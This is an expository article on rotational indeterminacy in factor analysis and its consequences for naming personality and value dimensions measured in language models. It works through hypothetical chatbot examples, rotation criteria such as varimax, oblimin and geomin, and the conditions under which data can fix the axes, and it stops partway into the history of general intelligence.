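# Rotational indeterminacy and the measurement of personality and values in language models

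## What is rotational indeterminacy?

Rotational indeterminacy is a property of factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that psychologists use to reduce many measurements to a few underlying dimensions. When an analysis yields two or more dimensions, researchers can rotate the axes that represent them to any angle without changing how well the result fits the correlations in the data. A psychologist who reports that people differ in "extraversion" and "agreeableness" has found a plane in which people differ and has also chosen two lines in that plane to name. The correlations support the plane, but other pairs of lines in it would fit them equally well.

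Charles Spearman devised factor analysis in 1904 for a single dimension, where rotation is impossible. Rotational indeterminacy became a problem when L. L. Thurstone and others extended the method to several dimensions. It matters for language models because researchers now give them personality questionnaires, value surveys and behavioural tests, run factor analyses on the results and name the factors they find.

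### The factor model

The data form a table. Each row contains one set of answers from a respondent, which can be a person, a language model, a model with a prompt that assigns it a persona, or one of several runs of the same model. Each column is an item, such as a questionnaire statement or a rated behaviour. Analysts usually standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compute the correlation between every pair of columns.

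Under the factor model, items correlate because they depend on a small number of unobserved variables, the factors. For one respondent,

x = Λf + e

Here x is the respondent's list of item scores and f is the respondent's position on each factor. The matrix Λ has one row per item and one column per factor, and its entries are the loadings, the weights that link items to factors. The last term, e, collects whatever is peculiar to each item, including measurement error. Take the factors to have variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with one another and with e, and let the parts of e be uncorrelated too. The correlations that the model implies are then

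R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix holding the variance peculiar to each item. To get the correlation between two items, multiply their loadings factor by factor and add up the products. An item's own squared loadings add up to its communality, the share of its variance that the factors together explain.

With one factor, the sum has a single term, so the correlation between two variables is the product of their loadings. In *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist William Revelle, six variables have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two therefore correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the first and third correlate 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. With one factor, it can recover the loadings, except that reversing all their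 signs gives the same correlations.

For several factors it does not, and the proof takes one line. Let T be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one that turns or reflects the axes while keeping them at right angles. Such a matrix satisfies TTᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Replace the loadings Λ by ΛT:

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The rotated loadings imply the same correlations. Each respondent's predicted answers also stay the same if their positions on the factors are rotated along with the loadings, because Λf = (ΛT)(Tᵀf). Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, give the same argument and point out that the estimation equations therefore have infinitely many solutions, all equally good statistically.

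Many psychologists prefer factors that may correlate. Thurstone saw no more reason to require uncorrelated mental traits than to require uncorrelated height and weight. If Φ is the matrix of correlations among the factors, the model becomes R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. This makes the solution even less determined. Peeters (2019) explains in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric* that any invertible matrix R* can now replace T, provided that Φ changes to R*⁻¹Φ(R*ᵀ)⁻¹. Statisticians call the change of axes orthogonal if the factors stay uncorrelated and oblique if they may correlate.

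With five factors, the usual number in human personality research, the transformation is a 5 × 5 matrix with 25 entries. Fixing each factor's variance at 1 removes five degrees of freedom, leaving 20 free parameters if the factors may correlate. Requiring all ten pairs of factors to be uncorrelated removes ten more, leaving 10 free angles, one for each pair of axes. For K factors, the counts are K(K−1) if the factors may correlate and K(K−1)/2 if they may not. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2025) shows that an analyst must supply at least that many constraints to pin the loadings down. The argument also covers yes-or-no answers and rating scales, because the same freedom exists whenever an answer depends on the respondent only through the product of loadings and factor positions, even if that dependence is nonlinear.

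### Eight behaviours on a circle

To illustrate this freedom, suppose that a laboratory rates many chatbots on eight behaviours and finds two factors. Suppose also that when we plot each behaviour as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings, the eight points lie 45 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.8. Multiplying loadings and adding, as above, gives a correlation of 0.64 × cos(angle between the behaviours) for every pair. Neighbouring behaviours correlate at 0.45, those at right angles at 0, those three steps apart at −0.45 and opposites at −0.64.

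| Behaviour | Angle | "Warmth" | "Assertiveness" | "Engagement" | "Bluntness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts an upset user | 0° | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Encourages the user and proposes a next step | 45° | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Makes firm recommendations | 90° | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Contradicts the user flatly | 135° | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the user's feelings | 180° | −0.80 | 0 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
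| Gives minimal answers and volunteers nothing | 225° | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Leaves every decision to the user | 270° | 0 | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Agrees and apologises | 315° | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.80 |

Analysts name a factor after the items that load most strongly on it. In an example from *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024), several anxiety items have large loadings on one factor, so a researcher would interpret that factor as anxiety. The factors in the table's first pair of loading columns would likewise be named warmth and assertiveness. Warmth runs from ignoring feelings to comforting, and assertiveness runs from leaving every decision to the user up to making firm recommendations.

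We can now turn both axes by 45 degrees, which gives the loadings in the last two columns. Each item's new loading on axis one is 0.71 times the sum of its old loadings, and its new loading on axis two is 0.71 times their difference (second minus first). Axis one now runs from minimal answers to encouragement and initiative, so "engagement" is a fair name for it. Axis two runs from agreeing and apologising to flat contradiction, so we can call it "bluntness". Comforting users, which was the purest sign of warmth, is now a mixture of high engagement and low bluntness.

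Rotating the axes leaves every correlation unchanged. The correlation between comforting and encouraging was 0.80 × 0.57 + 0 × 0.57 = 0.45 on the old axes, and it is 0.57 × 0.80 + (−0.57) × 0 = 0.45 on the new ones. The other 27 pairs also keep their correlations, as they would under a rotation by any other angle. One researcher could therefore report that chatbots vary in warmth and assertiveness, and another that they vary in engagement and bluntness, from the same data.

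Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the original axes. A is one standard deviation above average in warmth and average in assertiveness, and B is the reverse. On axis one, A leads by 1 to 0. After the axes are turned by 45 degrees, A is at (0.71, −0.71) and B is at (0.71, 0.71), so they tie on axis one. If the axes are turned by 60 degrees instead, B leads by 0.87 to 0.50. The distance between the two chatbots is √2, about 1.41, in all three cases.

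A's warmth has not changed. Warmth is still a direction in the plane, A is still further along it than B, and anyone who cares about warmth can go on measuring it. But the correlations do not support the further claim that warmth is one of the dimensions underlying chatbot behaviour while engagement is merely a blend of warmth and assertiveness, because warmth can equally well be described as a blend of engagement and low bluntness.

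The circle resembles the "interpersonal circumplex", on which psychologists have long mapped social behaviour using axes they name warmth and dominance. Two recent papers apply it to AI. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes it as a coordinate system for setting the manner of agents in negotiation experiments. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) has a language model score each message on the two axes, and presents them as examples that other personality dimensions could replace. The choice of axes needs little justification in these uses, because an engineer can reach every point of the plane with either pair, but it needs much more if someone claims that chatbots really vary along warmth and dominance.

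Revelle's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* reanalyses data on eight body measurements, including height, arm span, weight and chest width. Before rotation, every measurement loads positively on the first factor, which looks like overall size, and the second factor separates height from width. Rotating the factors by about 33 degrees gives two different ones, which the chapter labels "lankiness" and "stockiness". Both pairs of factors fit the data equally well.

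### What rotation can and cannot change

An orthogonal rotation leaves all of the following alone:

- **Fit.** Every measure of fit compares the observed correlations with the implied ones, and the implied ones stay the same.
- **Communalities.** In the circle each item keeps a communality of 0.64, because turning the axes does not alter its distance from the centre.
- **The factor space.** The plane itself, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, stays put while the axes move within it.
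- **Distances between respondents.** A and B remain √2 apart, so an analysis that groups similar models together by distance gives the same groups.
- **The accuracy of an unpenalised linear predictor that uses all the factors.** Suppose user ratings rise by one point for each unit of warmth and do not depend on assertiveness. On the turned axes the weights are 0.71 for engagement and −0.71 for bluntness, and every predicted rating is identical.

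It does change these:

- **Loadings,** and with them the names that analysts read off the loadings.
- **The variance credited to each factor.** In the body measurements, size accounts for 55.4% of the variance and the height-width contrast for 19.0%. Lankiness accounts for 41.7% and stockiness for 32.7%. Each pair adds up to 74.4%, so a statement that one factor "explains most of the variance" holds only for one set of axes.
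- **Scores on each factor.** These carry a further uncertainty, since they stay partly undetermined even after the axes are fixed, as Peeters (2026) explains in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*.
- **Rankings on each factor,** as with A and B.

Rotation leaves predictions unchanged only if the predictor uses every factor and treats all directions alike. If we drop the second axis in the example, a forecast based on warmth alone remains perfect, but one based on engagement alone gets worse. The lasso, a popular regression method that penalises the absolute size of each weight, also gives different results on different axes, because its penalty is smaller for a single weight of 1 than for two weights of 0.71.

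Orthogonal rotation preserves distances, but oblique rotation changes them unless the analyst corrects for the correlation between factors. If we describe A and B by warmth and engagement, two directions 45 degrees apart, their scores are (1, 0.71) and (0, 0.71), and Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of 1. The correct distance is √2, which the analyst can recover by allowing for the correlation of 0.71 between the two factors.

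### Sign, order and the number of factors

Like the rotation, the signs and order of the factors are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of a factor reverses all its loadings and scores, so "bluntness" becomes "agreeableness", with A now high and B low. In *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, Revelle (2025) halved every correlation in a table, and the software returned the same leading direction with all its signs flipped. Five factors allow 32 combinations of signs and 120 orders, or 3,840 versions in all. Most statisticians, including Cui and Xu, treat these versions as one solution because the axes lie along the same lines in every version and only their labels differ.

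Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras deal with Bayesian methods, which draw thousands of plausible loading matrices and then average them. The draws differ in rotation and in the sign and order of the factors, so the average of a loading is meaningless unless the draws are aligned first. Loadings from separate studies also need to be aligned before they are averaged.

Unlike the choice of axes, the number of factors affects how well the model fits the data. For example, one factor cannot reproduce the correlations from the eight-item circle, so the data can rule out a one-factor solution. In practice the evidence is often less clear. Revelle's chapter lists at least eight procedures for choosing the number of factors and finds that one of them, applied to a classic set of 24 mental tests, supports either one factor or four. Choosing a number fixes the dimension of the factor space but still leaves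 the orientation of its axes undetermined.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis normally gives definite directions, because it finds the weighted sum of the items with the greatest variance, then the sum with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. But a component is a summary computed from the items, whereas a factor is a supposed cause of them. Components also include the variance peculiar to each item along with the shared variance. For the six variables with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4, factor analysis recovers the loadings exactly, while Revelle shows that the first component gives 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, which are too high for the weaker items.

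The direction of the first component depends on which items the researcher happened to include. The eight-item circle has no unique first component, because variance is the same in every direction of the plane. If the researcher adds a ninth behaviour that is close in meaning to comforting an upset user and has the same loadings, the first component becomes warmth. If the added behaviour instead duplicates encouraging the user, the first component becomes engagement, even though the chatbots are the same in both cases. Analysts who keep several components also often rotate them to make them easier to name, which brings back all the rotational freedom of the factor model.

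### Confirmatory analysis and its fit indices

The analyses so far are exploratory. Software first estimates the loadings under constraints that *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) describes as arbitrary but mathematically convenient. The software then rotates the axes by a rule, most commonly varimax. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher instead states in advance which items load on which factors, fixes the remaining loadings at zero and tests whether such a model can reproduce the correlations.

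Two indices of fit appear in almost every such study. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on a more restricted baseline, usually one in which no items correlate, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit with a correction for the model's complexity, and its best value is 0. Researchers usually take a CFI of about 0.95 or more and an RMSEA of about 0.06 or less to indicate good fit. *An examination of the factorial and convergent validity of four measures* applies these thresholds to questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs. The thresholds come from simulations, and *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) argues that they hold only for data resembling those simulations. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (Liu, Liu and Okech,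 2026) works out separate thresholds for particular kinds of data.

How much a researcher can learn about the axes from a good fit value depends on how many loadings the model fixes at zero. With five correlated factors, it takes 20 suitably placed zeros, four per factor, to keep the axes from rotating. Peeters points out in the 2019 paper that a model with only those 20 zeros fits as well as any five-factor model can, because the zeros amount to a choice of rotation. Each additional zero is a claim that the data could contradict. In a 50-item questionnaire on five traits, where each item may load on only one trait, the researcher fixes 200 loadings at zero, and 180 of those can be tested against the data.

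Both situations arise on the circle. To fix the rotation, a model with two correlated factors needs one loading fixed at zero on each factor. If comforting loads only on factor one and firm recommendations load only on factor two, the factors are warmth and assertiveness. If encouraging and contradicting take those roles, the factors are engagement and bluntness. If comforting and encouraging take them, the factors are warmth and engagement, correlated at 0.71. All three models fit perfectly, with the same CFI and RMSEA. A stricter model, in which every behaviour loads on only one of warmth and assertiveness, does not fit. If encouraging the user and agreeing with apologies both loaded on warmth alone, they would have to correlate, but their correlation is zero.

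## How is a rotation chosen, and can the data ever determine it?

Correlations don't determine the angle of the axes, so an analyst who wants to name factors needs another basis for choosing an angle. Most rotation methods in use are based on Thurstone's idea that the right axes are those that give the most zeros in the loading matrix.

### Simple structure

Thurstone used the term "simple structure" for a pattern in which each item depends on only a few factors and each factor affects only a few items. In 1947 he wrote that he had not expected this idea to meet "a storm of protest from the statisticians" (quoted in Rohe and Zeng, 2023, *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*).

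One can treat simple structure as a hypothesis about nature. If a mind contains separate abilities, and an arithmetic test draws on only some of them, then some loadings are zero. The zeros appear when the axes line up with the abilities and disappear when the axes are turned. Finding many zeros at one angle and few at any other is then evidence about how the mind works. One can also treat simple structure as a convenience, since a factor that involves six items is easier to name than one that involves sixty. Most textbooks justify rotation this way, saying that it helps with interpretation. That is a fair reason to rotate, but it does not support a claim that the named trait exists.

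Thurstone meant simple structure as a hypothesis. He worried about whether a simple structure found in the data was the only one there, and he listed five criteria that he thought were probably enough to ensure uniqueness. He also printed a plot of points spread evenly inside a circle and warned that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

The hypothesis can fail in two ways. Some causes affect every measure, as fatigue affects every test in a battery, and these produce no zero loadings. A questionnaire can also have zero loadings because researchers wrote each question to measure one trait. Even when simple structure is used only for convenience, sparse loadings do not always make factors interpretable, according to earlier work cited in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*.

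### The main rotation criteria

Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the result by eye. After his death in 1955, computers made it practical to give every rotation a score and search for the best one. The most popular score is varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958. For p items, with λᵢₖ as the loading of item i on factor k, varimax picks the orthogonal rotation that maximises

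V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ λᵢₖ²)² ]

The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in column k, so V is high when each factor has a few large loadings and many close to zero. For example, if a single item has two loadings whose squares add up to 1, the sum of their fourth powers is 1 − 2λ₁²λ₂², which is greatest when one loading is zero.

Varimax assumes uncorrelated factors. It also works against a general factor, because a column in which every item has the same loading adds nothing to V. Kaiser first divided each item's loadings by the square root of its communality, so that poorly explained items would count as much as the others. He later advised against this step, but R's varimax function still applies it by default.

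Direct oblimin lets the factors correlate. In its commonest form it minimises

Q = Σₖ﹤ₗ Σᵢ λᵢₖ² λᵢₗ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of factors. Q measures how far the factors share items, and it reaches zero only if every item loads on a single factor. Oblimin therefore suits questionnaires in which each item has one job.

Geomin, which also usually allows correlated factors, asks less of each item. With K factors it minimises

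G = Σᵢ [ Πₖ (λᵢₖ² + ε) ]^(1/K)

which is the geometric mean of an item's squared loadings, summed over items, after adding a small constant ε to each. A geometric mean is small if any one of its terms is small. An item can therefore load on several factors and still score well, provided that it has a loading near zero somewhere. In simulations, Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017), in *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation*, found that ε = 0.01 gives satisfactory loadings in most situations.

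In target rotation, the analyst specifies the loadings that a theory predicts and rotates the factors to match them as closely as possible. The method assumes that the analyst roughly knows the answer in advance, and its result depends on the exact sizes of the loadings in the target. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* proposes a variant that needs only a table of similarities between items. In its demonstration, a language-processing model turns each question into 512 numbers and measures how similar the questions are in meaning. The software then picks the axes on which questions with similar meanings have the most similar loadings. Factors chosen this way should be easy to name, but their agreement with the wording of the questions is not evidence for them, because the rotation was chosen to produce that agreement.

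These are four methods among dozens. In a comment on Rohe and Zeng's paper, Yunxiao Chen and Gongjun Xu compared varimax with a rotation that minimises the sum of absolute values. In their simulations, varimax was more accurate when the factor scores had heavy tails and no exact zeros, and the other rotation was more accurate when half of the scores were exactly zero. So the best criterion depends on facts about the factors that the analyst is trying to discover. In another comment, Mark Pilling asked whether trying several rotations and keeping the most pleasing one is a form of p-hacking, which means running analyses until one gives the desired result.

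The choice of rotation also affects how precise the loadings appear to be. Zhang and Preacher (2015) compared four related criteria and found that the standard errors of the loadings were similar when each item belonged to one factor but differed when the pattern was more complex.

### Leaving the factors unrotated

Leaving the factors unrotated is also a choice. Reporting the first unrotated factor as a trait assumes that the most important cause of behaviour lies along the direction of greatest shared variance. Konstantin Siroki and Korbinian Strimmer made a similar point in the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, noting that principal components are already the result of a rotation.

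Suppose that researchers rate chatbots on two behaviours to do with rules and two to do with candour. Behaviours of the same kind correlate at 0.65 and behaviours of different kinds at 0.33. Here are three solutions that reproduce these correlations exactly:

| Behaviour | Unrotated 1 | Unrotated 2 | Varimax 1 | Varimax 2 | Oblimin 1 | Oblimin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows formatting instructions | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0 |
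| Keeps to stated limits | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Flags uncertain answers | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Corrects earlier mistakes | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.81 |

Without rotation, the analysis gives one general factor, which a researcher might call "good conduct", and a second factor that contrasts rule-following with candour. Varimax gives two separate traits, rule-following and candour, each with small loadings from the other pair of items. Oblimin gives the same two traits without the small loadings, but the traits correlate at 0.51. One researcher could therefore report that a single factor of good conduct dominates chatbot behaviour, and another could report two distinct traits, from the same four columns of data.

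A fourth description has a general factor, on which every item loads 0.57, and two narrower factors, one for each pair of items, on which the items in that pair also load 0.57. Yang Liu gave an example of this kind in response to Rohe and Zeng, and argued that correlated traits and a general trait with specific ones can both make sense in psychological theory.

### When the software has nothing to go on

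For the eight behaviours spaced evenly around a circle, the varimax criterion V has the same value at every angle. The squared loadings in each column always average 0.32 and the fourth powers average 0.1536, so each column contributes 0.1536 − 0.32² = 0.0512, and V is about 0.102. This holds even at 22.5 degrees, where no behaviour has a loading of zero on either factor.

Software still returns a pair of axes. If the criterion is exactly flat, the search finds no improvement and stops where it started. In real data, sampling error makes an otherwise flat criterion vary slightly with the angle, and the search moves to one of the resulting peaks. The output has the same format as for data with a pronounced simple structure, so a reader who sees only the final loadings and the word "varimax" cannot tell how much better the chosen angle was than the others.

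Adding a ninth behaviour determines which pair of axes varimax selects, just as it does for the first principal component. If the ninth behaviour duplicates comforting an upset user, V is 0.111 on the warmth and assertiveness axes and 0.091 on the engagement and bluntness axes. If it duplicates encouraging the user, the two values are swapped.

Geomin behaves differently on the circle. With ε = 0.01 and uncorrelated factors, G is 1.64 for warmth and assertiveness, 1.64 for engagement and bluntness, and 1.92 halfway between the two pairs. The two pairs are equally good solutions, and the starting point of the search determines which one the researcher sees.

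In less symmetrical data, one solution usually scores best, but the search can still stop at a local solution, which scores better than nearby rotations but not best overall. Nguyen and Waller (2023), in *Local minima and factor rotations in exploratory factor analysis*, simulated 16,000 data sets and ran more than 57 million rotations from different starting points, using varimax, oblimin, an entropy criterion and two forms of geomin. All five methods reached local solutions under some conditions, and geomin did so most often. Nguyen and Waller also looked for local solutions in a real data set with 54 personality items.

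Starting the search many times and keeping the solution with the best criterion value can still give the wrong solution. When Nguyen and Waller found several solutions, the one closest to the true loadings was typically the one with the most near-zero loadings (the highest hyperplane count), rather than the one with the best criterion value. Hattori and colleagues found a similar problem with geomin, where the best solution in the population can be only a local solution in a sample. They judged 100 random starts enough to show whether there are several solutions.

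At least one widely used tool, the R package psych, now has a function that tries many random starts and reports the hyperplane count of each result, according to the Personality Project's documentation. If a study gives only the name of its rotation, readers can't tell whether anyone checked for other solutions.

### Tests on objects with known dimensions

Both defenders and critics of factor analysis have tried it on objects whose dimensions they already knew. Thurstone calculated 20 measures of a set of boxes from their length, width and height, including the squares and logarithms of single dimensions, the areas and perimeters of faces, and the volume. He extracted three factors, rotated them to simple structure and recovered length, width and height.

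His choice of measures made this possible. Nine of the 20 depend on one dimension and nine more on two, so 27 of the 60 loadings should be close to zero when the axes lie along the box's edges. If every measure had depended on all three dimensions, as volume does, there would have been no zeros to guide the rotation.

*Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who has 11 measures of 63 metal blocks. Five of the measures are length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound, and the other six, such as weight and surface area, can be calculated from those five. Swift computes principal components, keeps those with more variance than a single item and applies varimax. The resulting three factors explain about nine-tenths of the variance but do not correspond to the five quantities that generated the data. Armstrong concluded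 that factor analysis by itself can mislead researchers developing a theory, and that they should state their expectations before they start.

Rotation explains only part of this failure. Once Tom Swift had kept three components, no rotation could have produced five dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, attributed the failure to his procedure. They repeated the exercise with a factor model instead of components, several checks on the number of factors and an oblique rotation, and recovered the known dimensions.

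So rotation to simple structure can find real dimensions when enough items depend on only some of those dimensions, when the analyst keeps enough factors and when the method lets correlated factors correlate. But Thurstone, Preacher and MacCallum could recognise the right answer because they knew it in advance, whereas personality researchers have no independent measure of the dimensions to check their factors against.

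The feeling that a factor makes sense is a poor substitute for measurement. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) factor-analyzed random numbers and got results that looked meaningful and were easy to interpret. A measure of reliability would have shown that the results were worthless, but two-thirds of the 46 then-recent papers that Armstrong and Soelberg surveyed reported none.

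### How non-Gaussian factors can fix the axes

The strongest argument that data can determine a rotation starts from the fact that the usual proof against it considers only correlations, and a data set contains more information than its correlations. In 1956 T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that this extra information does not help if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), because uncorrelated Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle.

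According to a theorem James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables form a cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If two factors are independent, the density of points at (x, y) is a product, f(x)f(y). If the cloud is also round, the density depends only on x² + y². The only smooth functions that turn a sum into a product in this way are exponentials, so f(x) must be proportional to exp(−cx²), a Gaussian. Independent factors that are not Gaussian therefore form a cloud whose shape shows where the axes are.

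One can detect that shape with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, a variable spread evenly between two limits has 1.8, and a variable that takes two values equally often has 1. Variables with a kurtosis above 3 are called leptokurtic, and most of their values lie close to the mean, with a few far away.

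Mixing independent variables brings the kurtosis closer to 3. Take two independent factors with variance 1 and kurtosis κ. The kurtosis along a direction at angle θ to the first factor is

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

If κ is 9, the kurtosis is 9 along each factor and 6 halfway between them. Varimax, applied to the respondents' scores, maximizes the sum of their fourth powers while the variances stay fixed. It therefore finds the axes with the greatest total kurtosis, which are the original axes when the factors are heavy-tailed.

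Rohe and Zeng proved this for noisy data. They assume that respondents are independent draws from one population and that each respondent's positions on the factors are independent of one another and leptokurtic. Under these assumptions, principal components followed by varimax recover every respondent's position, except for the sign and order of the factors, as the numbers of respondents and items grow. The same holds for the loadings if they meet the same conditions.

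Rohe and Zeng also argue that Thurstone was already testing the key assumption when he looked for "radial streaks", which are lines of points running out from the centre of a plot of one factor against another. A streak appears when most respondents are near zero on a factor and a few are far out along it. They prove that any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. The streaks are therefore visible evidence of the leptokurtosis that varimax needs to identify a rotation. Gaussian factors would produce a round plot, like the one that left Thurstone unconvinced.

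Their main example is a table recording which of 22,688 academic journals cite which others. With ten factors, the streaks line up with recognisable fields, including medicine, geology and dentistry. Most journals have nothing to do with dentistry and a few have a lot to do with it, so the distribution has a very heavy tail. Streaks were still present with 100 factors. The software had no information about the fields, and the rotation recovered them because the data are sparse in the way the theorem requires.

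### Do the assumptions hold for traits?

Human personality traits look less promising than academic fields. *New Insights into PCA + Varimax for Psychological Researchers*, by Pargent, Goretzko and von Oertzen, points out that psychologists usually treat traits as roughly normally distributed, with most people near the middle and few at either end. The paper looks for streaks in the answers of 687 people to 300 personality items, and in 1,821 variables recorded from the smartphones of 624 people. It finds streaks in the loadings but not in the people's scores.

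Streaks in the loadings and streaks in the scores support different claims. Software normally applies varimax to the loadings, where Pargent and colleagues expect streaks because test authors traditionally write each item to measure one construct. The axes can then be well determined and still reflect the questionnaire's design. Streaks in the scores would be better evidence that the respondents themselves differ along those axes, but they can also be an artefact. When Pargent and colleagues filled in missing values and processed the data badly, streaks appeared in the scores for components that had no sensible interpretation.

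If traits are only slightly heavier-tailed than the Gaussian, the axes are identifiable in principle but very hard to find. Marianna Pensky, who commented on Rohe and Zeng's paper, ran simulations with two independent factors and no noise at all. She measured the typical error in a respondent's score, in standard deviations:

| Kurtosis of the factors | Error with 100 respondents | Error with 500 respondents |
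|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With two factors, choosing the axes at random would give an average error of about 0.39 from the wrong angle alone. At a kurtosis of 3.25, varimax does little better than guessing, even with 500 respondents and perfect measurements. At a kurtosis of 9 it does well, although with 100 respondents the axes are still off by roughly 10 degrees. With 100 respondents at that kurtosis, the noisiest measurements Pensky tried raised the error from 0.17 to 0.36.

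Light tails cause a different problem. Kaizheng Wang, another commentator, described a case in which one factor splits respondents into two equal camps and the other is Gaussian. Varimax then turns the axes 45 degrees away from the truth, however much data there is, because mixing the two factors increases the total kurtosis. Something like this could happen if only half of the chatbots in a sample had been trained to refuse a certain kind of request. Methods from a neighbouring field, independent component analysis, can still find the true axes by looking for any departure from the Gaussian, but a researcher who used varimax out of habit would report two factors that are each a mixture of the true ones.

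Independence is harder to defend than heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng say that it is sufficient but not necessary for their result, and that varimax works well with correlated factors in practice. They cite Kaiser, who compared a closely related method with a more elaborate one for correlated factors in 40 or 50 studies and found that matching factors correlated at 0.99 on average. This is reassuring about how the methods behave, but the theorem does not cover correlated factors. If two streaks meet at 60 degrees, perpendicular axes cannot lie along both.

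Factors can also be uncorrelated without being independent, and then heavy tails may not favor any rotation. Suppose some respondents give extreme answers to everything and others stay near the middle of every scale. Scores can then have high kurtosis in every direction while the cloud remains perfectly round. Maxwell's theorem does not apply, because a respondent who is extreme on one factor is likely to be extreme on the others. High kurtosis on the rotated factors could be mistaken for support for that rotation. Only a comparison with other angles, or a plot, would show that there are no streaks.

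Even when the data determine the axes, the interpretation of those axes has to come from outside the data. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele made this objection in the same discussion. He added that a factor model is compatible with several causal explanations and does not show that a factor is a real entity with effects of its own. Rohe and Zeng agreed that the meaning of a factor comes from outside the analysis, but they saw no reason to ignore data once the purpose of the categories is clear.

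### Samples of about 50 models

Many studies that compare language models have around 50 of them to work with, half as many as the smallest sample in Pensky's simulations. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, worked out how many respondents varimax needs in an idealised case, where the analyst knows the factor scores exactly and lacks only the rotation. For K factors and n respondents, varimax fails if n is below some multiple of K². It succeeds if n is above some multiple of the larger of these two quantities:

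K log n / (κ − 3)² and K² log² n / (κ − 3)

With five factors, 50 models and a kurtosis of 4, K² is 25 and the larger of the two quantities is about 380. The theorem does not specify the multiples, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. Fifty models is in the range where the mathematics guarantees neither success nor failure. This comparison also ignores measurement error and the fact that models from the same developer are not independent draws.

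Checking the assumption is no easier. With 50 respondents whose scores are Gaussian, the standard error of an estimated kurtosis is about √(24/50), or 0.7, so a true value of 4 is hard to tell from the Gaussian value of 3. A single outlying model can also make a factor look very heavy-tailed. If 49 models have the same score and one differs, the kurtosis is 48.

Rohe and Zeng call this problem localisation and describe it as the biggest obstacle to using the method in practice. It affects large data sets too. In the preprint of the same paper (Rohe and Zeng, 2020), they analysed 300,000 newspaper articles and discarded 12 of 50 components because these were concentrated on relatively few articles. With 50 models, a researcher can at least plot the scores, count how many models make up each streak, and repeat the rotation without the most extreme models.

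## What did disputes over rotation settle in the study of human personality and values?

Psychologists have disagreed about axes for about a century, even though they can usually recruit hundreds or thousands of respondents. More questionnaires could not end these disputes, because the rival axes mostly lay in the same factor space. When opinion did shift, it was usually because of another kind of evidence, such as an experiment or the effects of a drug.

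### General intelligence and Gould's critique

Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general factor, which he called g. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), Thurstone rotated the factors from a large battery of tests to simple structure and reported separate abilities, including verbal ability and word fluency, with no general factor above them. According to Rohe and Zeng, Spearman was among the many who objected to rotating factors at all.

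The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this history to attack intelligence testing in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that g appears when the first axis runs through the middle of all the tests, as it does in principal component analysis. Turning the axes towards clusters of similar tests makes g disappear without losing any information. Gould concluded that g could not be a real entity, and that psychologists who treated it as one were guilty of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing.

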